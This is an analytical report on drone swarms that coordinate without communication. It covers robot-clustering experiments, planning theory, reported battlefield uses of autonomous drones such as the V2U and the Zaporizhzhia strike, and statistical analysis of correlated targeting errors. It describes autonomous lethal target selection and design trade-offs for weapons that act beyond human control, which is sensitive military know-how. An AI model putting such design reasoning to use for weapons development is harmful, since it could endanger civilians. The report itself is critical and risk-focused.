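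The average time to finish the work fell as the group grew from one robot to three, then rose with four and five. Two robots that met spent about four seconds avoiding each other, and if they met beside a pile, they could break it up as they turned. In a separate 20-minute test, a fourth robot added 20 robot-minutes of labour, but the extra encounters used up more than 13 of them. The average times come from only three runs for each group size, so the best number of robots is uncertain, but it is fairly clear that crowding slowed the work.

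The method still worked well when a robot broke down. The others avoided it like any other obstacle and soon collected any pucks it had been carrying. But the robots could not detect that the job was finished, so they kept taking pucks from the pile and putting them back. Gauci's robots had the same limitation and kept searching for other clusters after they had all gathered.

Beckers and colleagues also tried to choose where the pile would form. They placed a saucer in the arena as a seed, and three robots built the pile around it in 126 minutes. They then tried a plate and a saucer as competing seeds. After five hours, the plate sat on top of most of the pucks, and the robots were gradually moving the saucer towards it. The team remarked that neither would have happened in a simulation. Later, in *Clustering Objects with Robots That Do Not Compute*, Gauci, Chen and colleagues got robots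 to cluster objects with similarly minimal sensing, again without memory or arithmetic.

Beckers and colleagues argue that a trace has some advantages over a message because it needs no encoding, is already where it matters, and is still there when a busy robot arrives later. For a weapon, that persistence could be harmful. Smoke or wreckage might guide later drones to an area long after the people there have changed. An enemy could also light a fire to attract the drones without any access to their software or radios.

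### Planning together and acting apart

A designer can also treat coordination as one large planning problem. Before launch, people or, more likely, a computer works out the policies of all the units together. Each unit then follows its own policy using only what it observes.

For example, two drones might have to photograph two bridges, with drone A assigned to the northern one and drone B to the southern one. A rule that sends A south if it meets fog would lead both drones to photograph the southern bridge, because B can't learn about the fog and will go south anyway. A planner who considers the two policies together can see this in advance. The best plan may be for A to try the northern bridge despite the fog, or to go to a third place that B will never visit.

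The standard mathematical model for such problems is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. A Markov decision process is a situation that changes step by step, with the chance of each next state depending only on the present state and the action taken. "Partially observable" means the units get clues about the state instead of seeing it directly. "Decentralised" means each unit acts only on its own clues. All the units share one score, and the task is to find the set of policies with the best expected score.

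The number of possible policies grows extremely fast with the number of decisions. Suppose each unit makes three decisions, chooses between two actions each time, and gets one yes-or-no observation between decisions. It can be in 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different situations, depending on what it has observed, so it has 2⁷ = 128 possible policies. Two units have 128² = 16,384 pairs of policies. With five decisions each, they have more than four quintillion.

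Clever methods can skip most of these combinations, but Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that the problem is complete for a class called nondeterministic exponential time, even with two agents and a limited number of steps. This means that any method that solves every such problem exactly needs computing time that grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

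This result applies to the worst case and to exact solutions. Designers can still find good plans for small or well-structured problems and train approximate policies for larger ones, though they often won't know how far these are from the best. The lack of messages makes the planning harder as well as the flying. If the units could share all their observations instantly and without penalty, they could act as a single agent with several bodies. Planning for a single agent is also hard, but it generally belongs to an easier class of problem.

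Joint planning also can't ensure that all units detect the same thing. Suppose a plan tells every unit to switch areas when it detects a common signal, and each unit independently reads the signal correctly 90% of the time. Two units will disagree 18% of the time, and ten units will all read it correctly only about 35% of the time. If something happens that the planners didn't model, the policies may be badly wrong even when every unit's sensors are working.

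### Which tasks need messages?

Balch and Arkin made the most direct comparison, simulating one to five robots on three tasks. The robots carried objects back to a base (foraging), worked on objects where they found them (consuming), or covered the ground as if mowing a lawn (grazing). For each combination of group size and workload, Balch and Arkin measured how long the robots took to finish on 30 random layouts.

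Researchers compared robots without communication to robots that used one of two kinds of signal. The first was a single bit that showed whether a robot was still searching or had found work, so that searching robots could follow those that had found work. The second gave the location of the object.

| Task | Average improvement with the one-bit signal | Average improvement with the object's location |
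|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 16% | 19% |
| Consuming | 10% | 6% |
| Grazing | 1% | 1% |

The robots were already fairly effective without communication. In one grazing test, five of them finished about six times as fast as one. Most of the benefit of communication came from a single bit. Balch and Arkin note that a robot might sometimes infer this bit by watching how another robot moves. Depending on the conditions, the one-bit signal improved foraging by as much as 66% or made it 5% worse. Scheutz and Schermerhorn's *The Limited Utility of Communication in Simple Organisms* likewise found that communication brought simple simulated foragers only limited benefits and could do harm in some environments.

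Grazing gained almost nothing from messages because the robots could already see which ground others had covered. That was stigmergy, and the researchers could not switch it off. Searching an area can still require messages, because a drone that looks at a field from above leaves no mark on it. The next drone may search the same field again unless a planner has given them separate areas.

Tasks work well without messages when the units can get the information they need from the plan or their own sensors. They can visit a known list of places, cover separate strips of ground, keep a formation, gather together or add to a visible pile. They can also act at the same moment if someone sets the time beforehand and their clocks agree.

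Messages matter when one unit learns something that the others can't sense, that the plan did not allow for, and that should change what they do. For example, a distant unit may be lost when there is a spare to send, an object may have moved, or civilians may have entered the area. The nearest unit might detect the civilians, if its software can recognise them at all, but the others would continue as before.

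None of these experiments tested anything like lawful target selection. The researchers made recognition easy or supplied it. Balch and Arkin's simulated robots could always tell objects, obstacles and other robots apart within their range, and Gauci and colleagues put black skirts on their robots to make them stand out against white walls. In the puck experiment, every puck was a correct one to move, and a robot that took one from the wrong pile could later put it back. No task included an object that the robots had to leave alone, or one whose status could change as they approached it. The 16% gain in foraging measures how much faster the robots collected objects, so nobody can use it to estimate how many people would die because a warning never reached the other drones.

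## Which weapons have already been used or tested this way?

For decades, armed forces have had weapons that work in groups and find their own targets without communicating with each other. The older ones mostly look for something specific, such as a radar signal or engine heat. Newer drones compare camera images with a learned target profile, which can cover almost anything visible. The public evidence about these drones is much thinner, and some of it relies on one person's account.

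### Older weapons

The US CBU-97 cluster bomb releases ten submunitions, each of which throws out four small warheads. Each of the forty warheads scans the ground with an infrared sensor and fires a metal slug downwards if it detects something like a hot vehicle. The aircrew chooses where to drop the bomb but does not select the individual vehicles. No warhead can detect whether another has already hit the same vehicle. US aircraft dropped a later version on Iraqi forces in 2003.

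The US Navy's CAPTOR mine held a homing torpedo in a capsule moored to the seabed. It listened for submarines and released the torpedo when it detected one. The navy chose where to lay each mine, which might then select a target months later. There is no public record of a CAPTOR sinking anything.

Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. It searches for radar signals and dives at the transmitter. A crew can launch several Harpies towards the same air defences without any of them needing information about the others.

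The Straits Times reports that when a crew fires a salvo of Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missiles, the first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next-highest, and so on. The missiles can do this using instructions loaded before firing, so they don't have to exchange messages.

These weapons make mistakes too, but a radar transmitter or a submerged submarine is much more likely to be military than a truck is. Their record is therefore weak evidence of how well a drone can choose among the people and vehicles its camera picks up.

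### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

The Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, which New Scientist made public in June 2026, is the closest reported case to the ten unconnected drones described at the start. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the drone company Aero Center, described the test at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024.

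Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* reports that operators assigned ten quadcopters a section of the front to search. The drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator" mode, in which they attacked whatever their recognition software picked out. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes the reported result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck."

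If this account is right, people chose the area and supplied the recognition software, which then selected the soldiers and the truck as targets. But the account depends on Kokhanovskyy's word. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and there is no video of the attack. New Scientist also spoke to Major Danylo Polozhukho, but he had no part in the test and said that his unit always keeps an operator in control.

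Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the story. Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and he says officials are discussing with defence companies whether to relax that rule. But he was describing something the rule forbids, at an event run by his own country's embassy. That makes it somewhat less likely that he made the whole story up, though it doesn't make the details reliable.

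The inspection is weak evidence of what the drones did. The piloted drones arrived after the attack, and another weapon could have caused the deaths and destroyed the truck, since the nearby town was heavily contested. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons-technology specialist at the University of Notre Dame, says in Salon that the drones may not have selected the targets independently, because some reports describe them as preprogrammed. "Preprogrammed" could mean that the crew entered the position of a known truck, which would leave the software no choice of target. It could also mean that the crew set a search area and let the software choose the target within it, which fits Kokhanovskyy's description.

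It is also unclear whether the ten drones could communicate with each other. Kokhanovskyy said there was "no connection to the drone at all", but he was explaining why the crew could not watch the video. Small Wars Journal describes the group as a small swarm that cut its communications link, which again seems to mean the link to people. The drones may have had no working radios, or they may have exchanged data without anyone reporting it. The reported result doesn't show which, because nobody has published what each drone did. Several may have dived at the same truck, and others may have found nothing.

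UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, adds that nobody knows how well the drones chose targets compared with human pilots. It also notes that drones sent to attack anything in an area could hit friendly troops or civilians.

Several outlets called this the first time that fully autonomous drones had killed people. A 2021 United Nations report had already raised the possibility that a Turkish Kargu-2 quadcopter had attacked autonomously in Libya, though Glavcom notes that nobody confirmed any deaths. According to McAuliffe, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had struck targets in occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. He gave no date for the strikes and said that Ukraine had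 not mass-produced the drone.

### Russia's V2U

The evidence about Russia's V2U attack drone is better, because Ukrainian specialists have recovered several and taken them apart. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence published details of the drone's parts and suppliers. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes the agency as saying that the drone's key feature is an ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence." Specialists can tell from the hardware whether a drone carries a suitable computer, but not how often Russian crews let the software choose the target.

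Those early V2Us could also communicate. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia's AI-powered V2U strike drone* says operators could use this connection to take manual control. A person might therefore have been able to take over an early V2U, even though it could choose its own target.

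Later versions appear to lack that option. McAuliffe writes that V2Us recovered in late 2025 no longer contained the external communications systems that would suggest operator control. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* also reports that Ukrainian analysts found none of the communication components an operator would need, and concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. How much control people have over a V2U can therefore depend on when it was built.

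It is harder to establish how V2Us behave as a group. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) says that Russia has reportedly used them in groups of two to about six, but that Ukrainian military intelligence did not address whether they can act as a swarm. Much of what is claimed about their group behaviour comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister.

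Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* describes a 24 May report by Beskrestnov. Seven drones formed a circle above the village of Velykyi Burluk, then reportedly dived towards a cluster of cars and people in the marketplace. One had colourful markings on its wings, which Beskrestnov said allow the drones to recognise each other. His account doesn't establish whether the software picked out the cars and people or a planner had chosen the marketplace beforehand.

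Seven drones with the same instruction would look much the same from the ground, so the circle does not prove coordination. The markings are stronger evidence, although a crew might also paint wings to tell its drones apart before launch. CSIS accepts the coordination claim and lists visual markings among the behaviour observed on the battlefield. If the late-2025 drones had no communications equipment, any coordination in flight must have depended on sight or on instructions loaded beforehand.

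One weakness of following by sight is that a V2U that loses sight of the drone ahead of it may move up in the order and bring its followers with it, according to The Straits Times. Suppose red, orange and yellow drones are to attack the first, second and third targets. If the orange drone loses sight of the red one behind a cloud, its software might treat the red drone as lost and send the orange one to the first target. The yellow drone might then move up to the second target, leaving no drone to attack the third. With a working radio, the red drone could report that it was still flying.

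The newspaper describes this as a risk but doesn't link it to a particular attack, so how often it happens is unknown. The design could still plausibly cause it, because an unseen drone is easy to mistake for one that is gone.

Russia may be adding other roles to the group. Fakty's *Розвідник з ШІ* (2025) reports Beskrestnov's account of a reconnaissance V2U that lands by parachute. He thought the most important question was how the scouts and attack drones work together. Crews might recover a scout's images and load them into attack drones before the next launch. The drones would then share information without sending messages in flight, but the information would be out of date by the time the attack drones arrived.

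The same approach seems to have spread to a cheaper Russian drone, the Molniya. In Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*, Beskrestnov describes one with a camera and a computer but no control antenna. He had previously seen this arrangement only on the V2U.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The New York Times reported in August that software had chosen the exact target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the newspaper's findings, which came from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage.

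According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, operators had sent the drone to that particular petrol station. Once there, the software picked the aim point, which was probably the station's propane tanks. The drone instead hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded. The software may therefore have recognised what its developers wanted it to, but the drone still killed people somewhere else.

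According to Rzeczpospolita, the recovered drones' lack of communication antennas proves little on its own, because a drone can also fly a fixed route without them. The contents of the onboard computer are much better evidence. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that investigators could read the computer's unencrypted object-recognition software. Rzeczpospolita reports that the computer held images of terrain and code for recognising and attacking certain objects, including propane tanks.

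This is unusually good evidence for a battlefield incident, but most of the people interpreting it are Ukrainian officials or experts, and some of the hardware the newspaper's journalists saw came from two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said the incident would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings are confirmed.

McAuliffe describes the drone's targeting as less comprehensive than the V2U's, because people had already chosen the petrol station. That seems more accurate than calling the drone fully autonomous, as news reports often did, because choosing a tank within a petrol station is a much smaller decision than choosing what to attack anywhere in a town. Nothing in these accounts indicates that the drone was part of a coordinated group, so the strike is evidence about weapons without an operator link but not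 about swarms.

### The Swedish test

The Swedish ALMA test of January 2026 also used a single drone. ALMA is a low-cost loitering munition from BAE Systems Bofors, and a Swedish company, Scaleout Systems, supplied the recognition software. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked the possible targets, flew to an armoured engineering vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. The mission took less than 320 seconds.

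People had made much of the decision beforehand. They set the parameters for attacking an armoured engineering vehicle. The drone also relied on a map drawn by people, according to Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. The software found an object that fitted those instructions and rated it the best match.

Tom's Hardware reported in its headline that the drone had "zero external comms", but its article also says that a designated pilot remained available as a safeguard. A pilot can take over only through some connection to the drone, so the drone most likely had a link but didn't need it for the mission. The test shows that software running on the drone can complete the sequence from search to attack. One successful run on a prepared mission does not establish an error rate, and neither the company nor BAE has tested the drone in combat.

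### Networked swarms and piloted raids

The best-known drone swarms rely on communication between their members. In October 2016, three US Navy jets released 103 small, unarmed Perdix drones over California. The drones shared data and adjusted their formation together, so the Pentagon's video of them is not evidence of a swarm operating without communication.

Ukraine's networked systems also leave the choice of target to a person. Pasika drones wait in the air for an operator to identify the targets and order the attack. The Straits Times describes a small swarm from Swarmer, in which one operator uses a scout drone to find a target and two bomber drones then attack it automatically. Swarmer says it has tested up to 25 drones together.

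The Pentagon's Swarm Forge programme is developing similar systems. On 13 January 2026, one operator directed three armed drones to hit three separate targets at a military range in Florida, according to Auterion (2026), a US company that makes drone software. Defense and Munitions reports that the operator assigned the objectives and authorised lethal force, while the software handled navigation, formation and final guidance. If a drone is lost, Auterion's system uses messages to reassign its target to another drone. The V2Us reportedly attempt to do the same by sight.

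RTVI, reporting on a later Bloomberg visit to Maryland, describes an Auterion demonstration with five quadcopters. The operator pointed out a tank about 200 metres away and assigned each drone a different part of it. The drones then hit the tank one after another with chalk charges. Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, says that a person must currently confirm any target the software chooses, but that a system without this step is technically possible.

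Meier also says that drones supported by Auterion have made about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, but claims only hundreds with automatic recognition. Companies often use "autonomous" for a drone that guides itself to a target chosen by a person, so the larger figure doesn't mean that software chose that many targets.

On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine released roughly 100 drones from wooden containers near Russian airbases spread across several time zones. Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) says that individual pilots reportedly flew the drones, one pilot for each, though the attack looked like the work of an autonomous swarm. The operation is evidence of careful human planning, but it reveals little about what happens when nobody can intervene.

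### The cases compared

The late-2025 V2U is probably the best recent comparison for a swarm whose members communicate with neither an operator nor each other, because specialists have examined its hardware. The Bakhmut test may be a closer match, but far less is known about it.

| Case | What people chose | What the machine chose | Operator link | Messages between units | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
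| Sensor-fuzed submunitions | Where to drop the bomb | Which vehicle to hit | No | No | Strong; established weapon with combat use |
| CAPTOR mine | Where to lay the mine | Which submarine to attack, and when | No | No | Strong on design; no known combat use |
| Harpy | Search area and type of radar | Which transmitter to attack | No | None needed | Strong on basic design |
| Brimstone salvo | Launch and order of priority | Which object fits each missile's place in the order | None needed after launch | None needed | Good on design |
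| Bakhmut test, about 2024 | Area to search | Reportedly, soldiers and a truck | Reportedly none | Unknown | Weak; one drone maker's account, no video |
| V2U, early 2025 | Unclear; probably the area | Targets, at least some of the time | Yes, by mobile network | Unclear | Good on hardware, weaker on behaviour |
| V2U, late 2025 | Unclear; probably the area | Probably the targets | Apparently none | Apparently none; reportedly follow wing colours | Fairly good on hardware, weaker on coordination |
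| ALMA test, January 2026 | Map and type of target | Which object to strike | Not needed; pilot on standby | Single drone | Fair; a company demonstration |
| Zaporizhzhia strike, July 2026 | A petrol station | Aim point, probably propane tanks | Apparently none | No group reported | Fairly good; readable code, mostly Ukrainian analysis |
| Perdix, 2016 | The mission | Positions in the formation | Yes | Yes | Good; public military test |
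| Pasika | Area and targets | Flight path | Yes | Yes | Fair; company and user accounts |
| Swarmer's three-drone group | Target, found with the scout | How the bombers carry out the attack | Yes | Yes | Fair; company and press accounts |
| Florida trial, January 2026 | Targets and permission to strike | Route, formation and final guidance | Yes | Yes | Fair; company account of a test before military observers |
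| Operation Spider's Web, 2025 | Targets, with one pilot for each drone | Little, by most accounts | Yes | None reported | Strong that it happened; less certain on how pilots flew the drones |

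## How well can the group's behaviour be predicted?

Scharre (2016) writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security, that people keep control of an autonomous system by predicting how it will behave where they plan to use it and by correcting it if it goes wrong. A crew that launches drones without a communications link can't correct them, so its control depends entirely on how well it predicted their behaviour.

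To predict what a group will do, a crew has to understand the rule each unit follows, know what the units will meet, and work out the units' combined effect. Being able to do one of these doesn't mean the crew can do the others. A pressure mine's rule is easy to understand, but the soldiers who lay it don't know whether a tank or a school bus will drive over it. Even with good traffic figures for one mine, they would struggle to predict the harm from a whole minefield, because drivers who see an explosion on one road may take another.

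### Understanding a weapon and predicting it

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), discusses two qualities that people want from military AI. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if people can follow its reasons. The mine is understandable but often unpredictable. A learned image classifier that has sorted the same bottles in the same factory for a year is predictable from its record, even if nobody can explain how it works.

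The factory classifier's record is a much weaker guide to its performance if someone moves the classifier to a field. Without knowing which features it responds to, nobody can tell in advance whether mud or a low sun will cause it to make errors. The campaign group Article 36 argues that users need a sufficient understanding of a weapon because without it they also can't predict the weapon's behaviour.

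In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, the International Committee of the Red Cross also distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which concerns how it will perform in a particular circumstance. Predictability can mean knowing the process by which a system works (the narrow sense) or knowing the outcome (the broad sense). A crew may know that its drone will dive at whatever best matches a truck without knowing which vehicle that will be, and the people on the ground need the crew to be right about the outcome.

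A weapon's surroundings can make it easier or harder to predict, even if the weapon is simple. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, discusses Goalkeeper and Phalanx, two defensive guns that fire automatically at incoming projectiles. Because the guns stay in one position, their operators can learn the surroundings and know roughly where the guns will apply force. A drone's crew has neither advantage when the drone is searching several square kilometres that they last saw an hour ago, even if its software is no more complicated.

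Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) conclude in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that predictability and understandability are neither fixed nor universally measurable. Both depend partly on the user's ability to understand the system and partly on where the user sends it. A manufacturer therefore can't certify a drone as predictable for every user and location. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* adds that it is still unclear how anyone could measure or enforce a required level of predictability, which is a problem for proposals to ban unpredictable weapons.

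### Does removing the network help?

Verbruggen judges decentralised swarms to be less predictable mainly because of emergent behaviour, meaning patterns in the group that are not written into any single unit's rules. The number of possible interactions grows exponentially as a swarm gets bigger. Ten units that can each be in any of five states have nearly ten million possible combinations. Engineers can check that every unit meets its specification without learning how the group will behave. Designers also often use randomness to break ties between units, which makes it harder to reproduce an error and find its cause.

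Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, attributes the difficulty of prediction to non-linear coupling, in which a small local change can have a disproportionately large effect on the whole group. A simple example would be the V2U drones, which may all move up one place when one loses sight of another. Hälterlein also cites a US Defense Science Board study that found it hard to predict whether a group's adaptive responses would help or harm a mission. His article analyses military thinking about swarms and contains no measurements of drones, so it explains the concern but gives little evidence of how large the problem is.

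Under the same theory, drones with no network should be easier to predict. Hälterlein writes that systems with many linearly coupled parts are less prone to failure than those with non-linear coupling. Ten drones that neither signal nor sense each other have no direct coupling. If a navigation fault sends one off course, the other nine fly as they would have anyway. The group's effect is then the sum of ten separate effects, and an analyst can study five states of one drone instead of ten million combinations.

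This reasoning works well for drones that go to places far apart, but less well for drones that attack the same area, because they can still affect each other through smoke, wreckage and fleeing people. Verbruggen's account of emergence includes interactions between units and their environment. Hälterlein lists coupling with the environment as a source of failure separate from interactions inside the swarm, so removing the radios does not eliminate it.

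Drones that do not communicate can still affect one another's error rates. Suppose a drone has a 2% chance of a wrong strike over undisturbed ground and a 10% chance when smoke hides part of the scene. Fifty drones arrive one after another, and the first explosion leaves smoke over the area for all the rest. Multiplying the 2% rate by fifty gives one expected wrong strike, but the correct figure is 0.02 + 49 × 0.10, or about 4.9. Even if tests of a single drone had measured both error rates perfectly, planners would get the forecast wrong if they forgot that the first drone changes what the others see.

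Whether a lack of communication makes the group more predictable therefore depends heavily on how close together the drones are in space and time. Fifty drones over fifty distant airfields are nearly fifty separate attacks, but fifty drones over one market town are not, even if none of them can detect the others.

### The same average with a different risk

Suppose the planners space 50 drones so widely that no strike affects another, and each drone has a 2% chance of making a wrong strike during the mission. The average number of wrong strikes is 50 × 0.02 = 1. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

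A drone that wrongly attacks only one in 10,000 of the harmless objects it assesses still has about a 2% chance of a wrong strike on a mission where it assesses 200 of them. The longer it can search, the more such chances it gets. Scharre compares the American HARM missile, which flies for about four and a half minutes, with the Harpy, which can search for over two and a half hours. Both home in on radar, but the same flaw would give the Harpy many more opportunities to find a wrong target.

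He also describes how US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army investigators called this rate, 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements, unacceptable. But there were 60 batteries, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board put the number of possible encounters in the millions. The two errors, which killed people aboard both aircraft, were a tiny fraction of those encounters.

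The average of one wrong strike holds whether or not the drones' errors are related. The spread around that average does not. For N units, each with error probability p, the standard deviation of the number of wrong strikes is:

SD = √(N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ])

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two drones' errors. It is 0 if one drone's error gives no information about another's, and 1 if either all the drones err or none does. With independent errors (ρ = 0), the bracket equals 1 and the standard deviation is about 1. With a correlation of 0.3, the bracket is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, and the standard deviation rises to about 3.9.

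The chance of a disaster depends on how the drones' errors come to be related, as well as on how strongly they are correlated. In one simple model, a shared condition decides the outcome for the whole group on 30% of missions. On those missions, there is a 2% chance that all fifty drones strike wrongly, and otherwise none does. On the other 70% of missions, each drone independently has a 2% chance of error. The correlation between any two drones' errors is then 0.3.

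| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 in this model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong strikes | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | about 1 | about 3.9 |
| Chance of at least one wrong strike | 64% | 45% |
| Chance of ten or more | about 1 in 20 million | about 1 in 170 |

The chance of at least one wrong strike falls when errors are correlated, because the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer missions. A crew whose drones make correlated errors would see more missions without a mistake and could easily conclude that it had the safer weapon. An assessment based only on average harm wouldn't correct that impression, since the average is the same whether or not errors are correlated.

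Other models give different figures for the same correlation. Under the beta-binomial model, which draws a new error rate for each mission, the chance of at least one wrong strike is about 14% and the chance of ten or more is between 3 and 4%. The 2% error rate and the correlation of 0.3 do not come from a real weapon. But in a large group even a small correlation can greatly increase the variance, which is multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)ρ. For fifty drones, a correlation of 0.05 would multiply it by about 3.5.

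### Why fifty drones can make one mistake

A common-cause error is one flaw or one deception that makes many units fail in the same way. Scharre uses the engineering term "common-mode failure" and gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011. The plant had 13 backup generators, which would seem ample if each failed for its own reasons. An earthquake cut the grid power, and then a tsunami more than 40 feet high came over the 30-foot flood walls and knocked out 12 of the generators.

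Identical drones also share sources of error. They all run the same software, so a programming error in one is present in every other. Their classifiers learned from the same images, so if nearly all the trucks in those images were military, every drone may treat a farmer's truck as a target. Weather can affect the whole group at once, for instance if fresh snow changes how vehicles look from above. An enemy who finds a decoy that fools one drone has probably found one that fools them all. Scharre warns that adversaries can exploit a weapon's predictable behaviour in this way, so a simple rule that helps the crew forecast what its drones will do can also help the enemy.

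Human soldiers make terrible mistakes, but they tend to make different ones. Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of people across a battlefield would make precisely the same mistake in the same way. Soldiers' errors are not independent, because soldiers share training, orders and prejudices, but they are probably much less correlated than the errors of copies of one program. One soldier's refusal to shoot can also make others reconsider.

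A shared cause can also make weak evidence look strong. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missile launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. One condition had produced all five reports, so they were not independent evidence. Similarly, if ten drones all classify a bus as a military truck, they may agree only because they share a classifier.

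Drones that don't communicate may not fail independently. Cutting communication removes one way for errors to spread, but it doesn't remove errors that every drone had before launch.

Designers could reduce the correlation by giving half the drones different software. A programming error in one version would then affect at most 25 drones. But two classifiers trained on similar images might still make the same mistakes, and the team would have to test two programs instead of one. Spazian and colleagues report a similar difficulty with backup systems, which can introduce new risks by making the whole system more complex.

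### What a clean test record leaves open

Suppose a drone completes 300 test missions without a wrong strike. If its true error rate were 1% per mission, a run that good would happen only about 5% of the time, so the upper 95% confidence bound on its error rate is about 1%. If 50 drones each had that 1% error rate and erred independently, the chance of at least one wrong strike on a mission they all flew would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

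To bring the 39% down to 5% with the same confidence, the testers would need about 2,900 trials in a row without a failure. If even one trial failed, they would need more. The calculation assumes that test conditions match those on the battlefield and that the trials are independent.

Common causes of failure undermine the second assumption. If the team flew its 300 trials on ten days, 30 a day, it had 300 chances to discover a fault that strikes drones at random, but only ten to discover a kind of weather that makes every drone fail. Ten days without such weather are compatible, at the same 95% level, with its occurring on up to 26% of days, and more flights on those same ten days would hardly lower that figure.

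UNIDIR (2021), which studied data problems in military systems, warns that autonomous systems can't always be expected to perform in real use as they did in testing. It describes some of their failures as "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". A commander can therefore foresee that something will go wrong but not what, which complicates the question of criminal blame.

Ordinary testing can also miss existing faults. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) tested how small drones change between flight modes, such as from following a route to landing. Its tool, SaFUZZ, used fuzzing, which means giving software many unusual or randomly varied inputs to see what breaks. It found seven types of failure. The drones' developers had found only one of these in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights.

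The researchers then tried six of the failures on physical drones, and four happened as they had in simulation. In one, the drone switched rapidly between landing and continuing its mission, and a test pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. A crew without an operator link could not have done that. The two that did not recur involved the geofence (a virtual boundary meant to keep a drone inside its area) and the handling of emergencies. The researchers suspected that the simulator did not model the geofence very realistically. A team that relied on it to check a weapon's boundary could therefore get a misleading result.

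### Proofs and simulations of swarms

Formal verification tries to avoid the limits of sampling by proving that a mathematical model of a system has a stated property. In model checking, a computer explores every state the model can reach. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) applied this to a few robots moving towards assigned goals. In three configurations, the checker found no violation in any reachable state, and the robots reached their destinations in all five runs of the actual control software. In other configurations, the model predicted collisions or congestion, which also occurred when the researchers ran the software.

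That is a good result for a small system, but the number of states grows very quickly with the number of robots. Drones that never affect each other would be far easier to check, since a proof about one would apply to every copy. The proof would still cover only what the model includes. If the model leaves out smoke, the computer can check every state without finding the problem that produced 4.9 wrong strikes instead of one.

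*Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey, describes a form of model checking that calculates how likely a system is to meet a requirement. Researchers increasingly use it to generate controllers with probabilistic guarantees, and some have begun to include deep-learning perception in their models. For a weapon, the guarantee might be a less than 1% chance of leaving its area. The guarantee depends on the probabilities entered into the model. If someone enters a 2% recognition error measured in clear air, the result will be precise but wrong for smoke.

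Simulation can handle larger groups, but it can't prove anything about all possible cases. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) simulated 34 drones that communicated by radio to form a picture. Some runs removed between 10% and 75% of the drones at random, and half of all messages were lost in the hardest setting. When repeated, 1,920 earlier runs gave exactly the same results.

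This repeatability comes from the simulator, which is deterministic given its starting values. The simulated drones all exchange messages, decide and move in synchronised steps, and their random motor errors stay within a fixed limit. Real drones' clocks drift, and gusts of wind have no fixed limit. The study is useful for comparing methods under equal conditions, but its exact reproducibility doesn't mean that 34 real drones would do the same thing twice.

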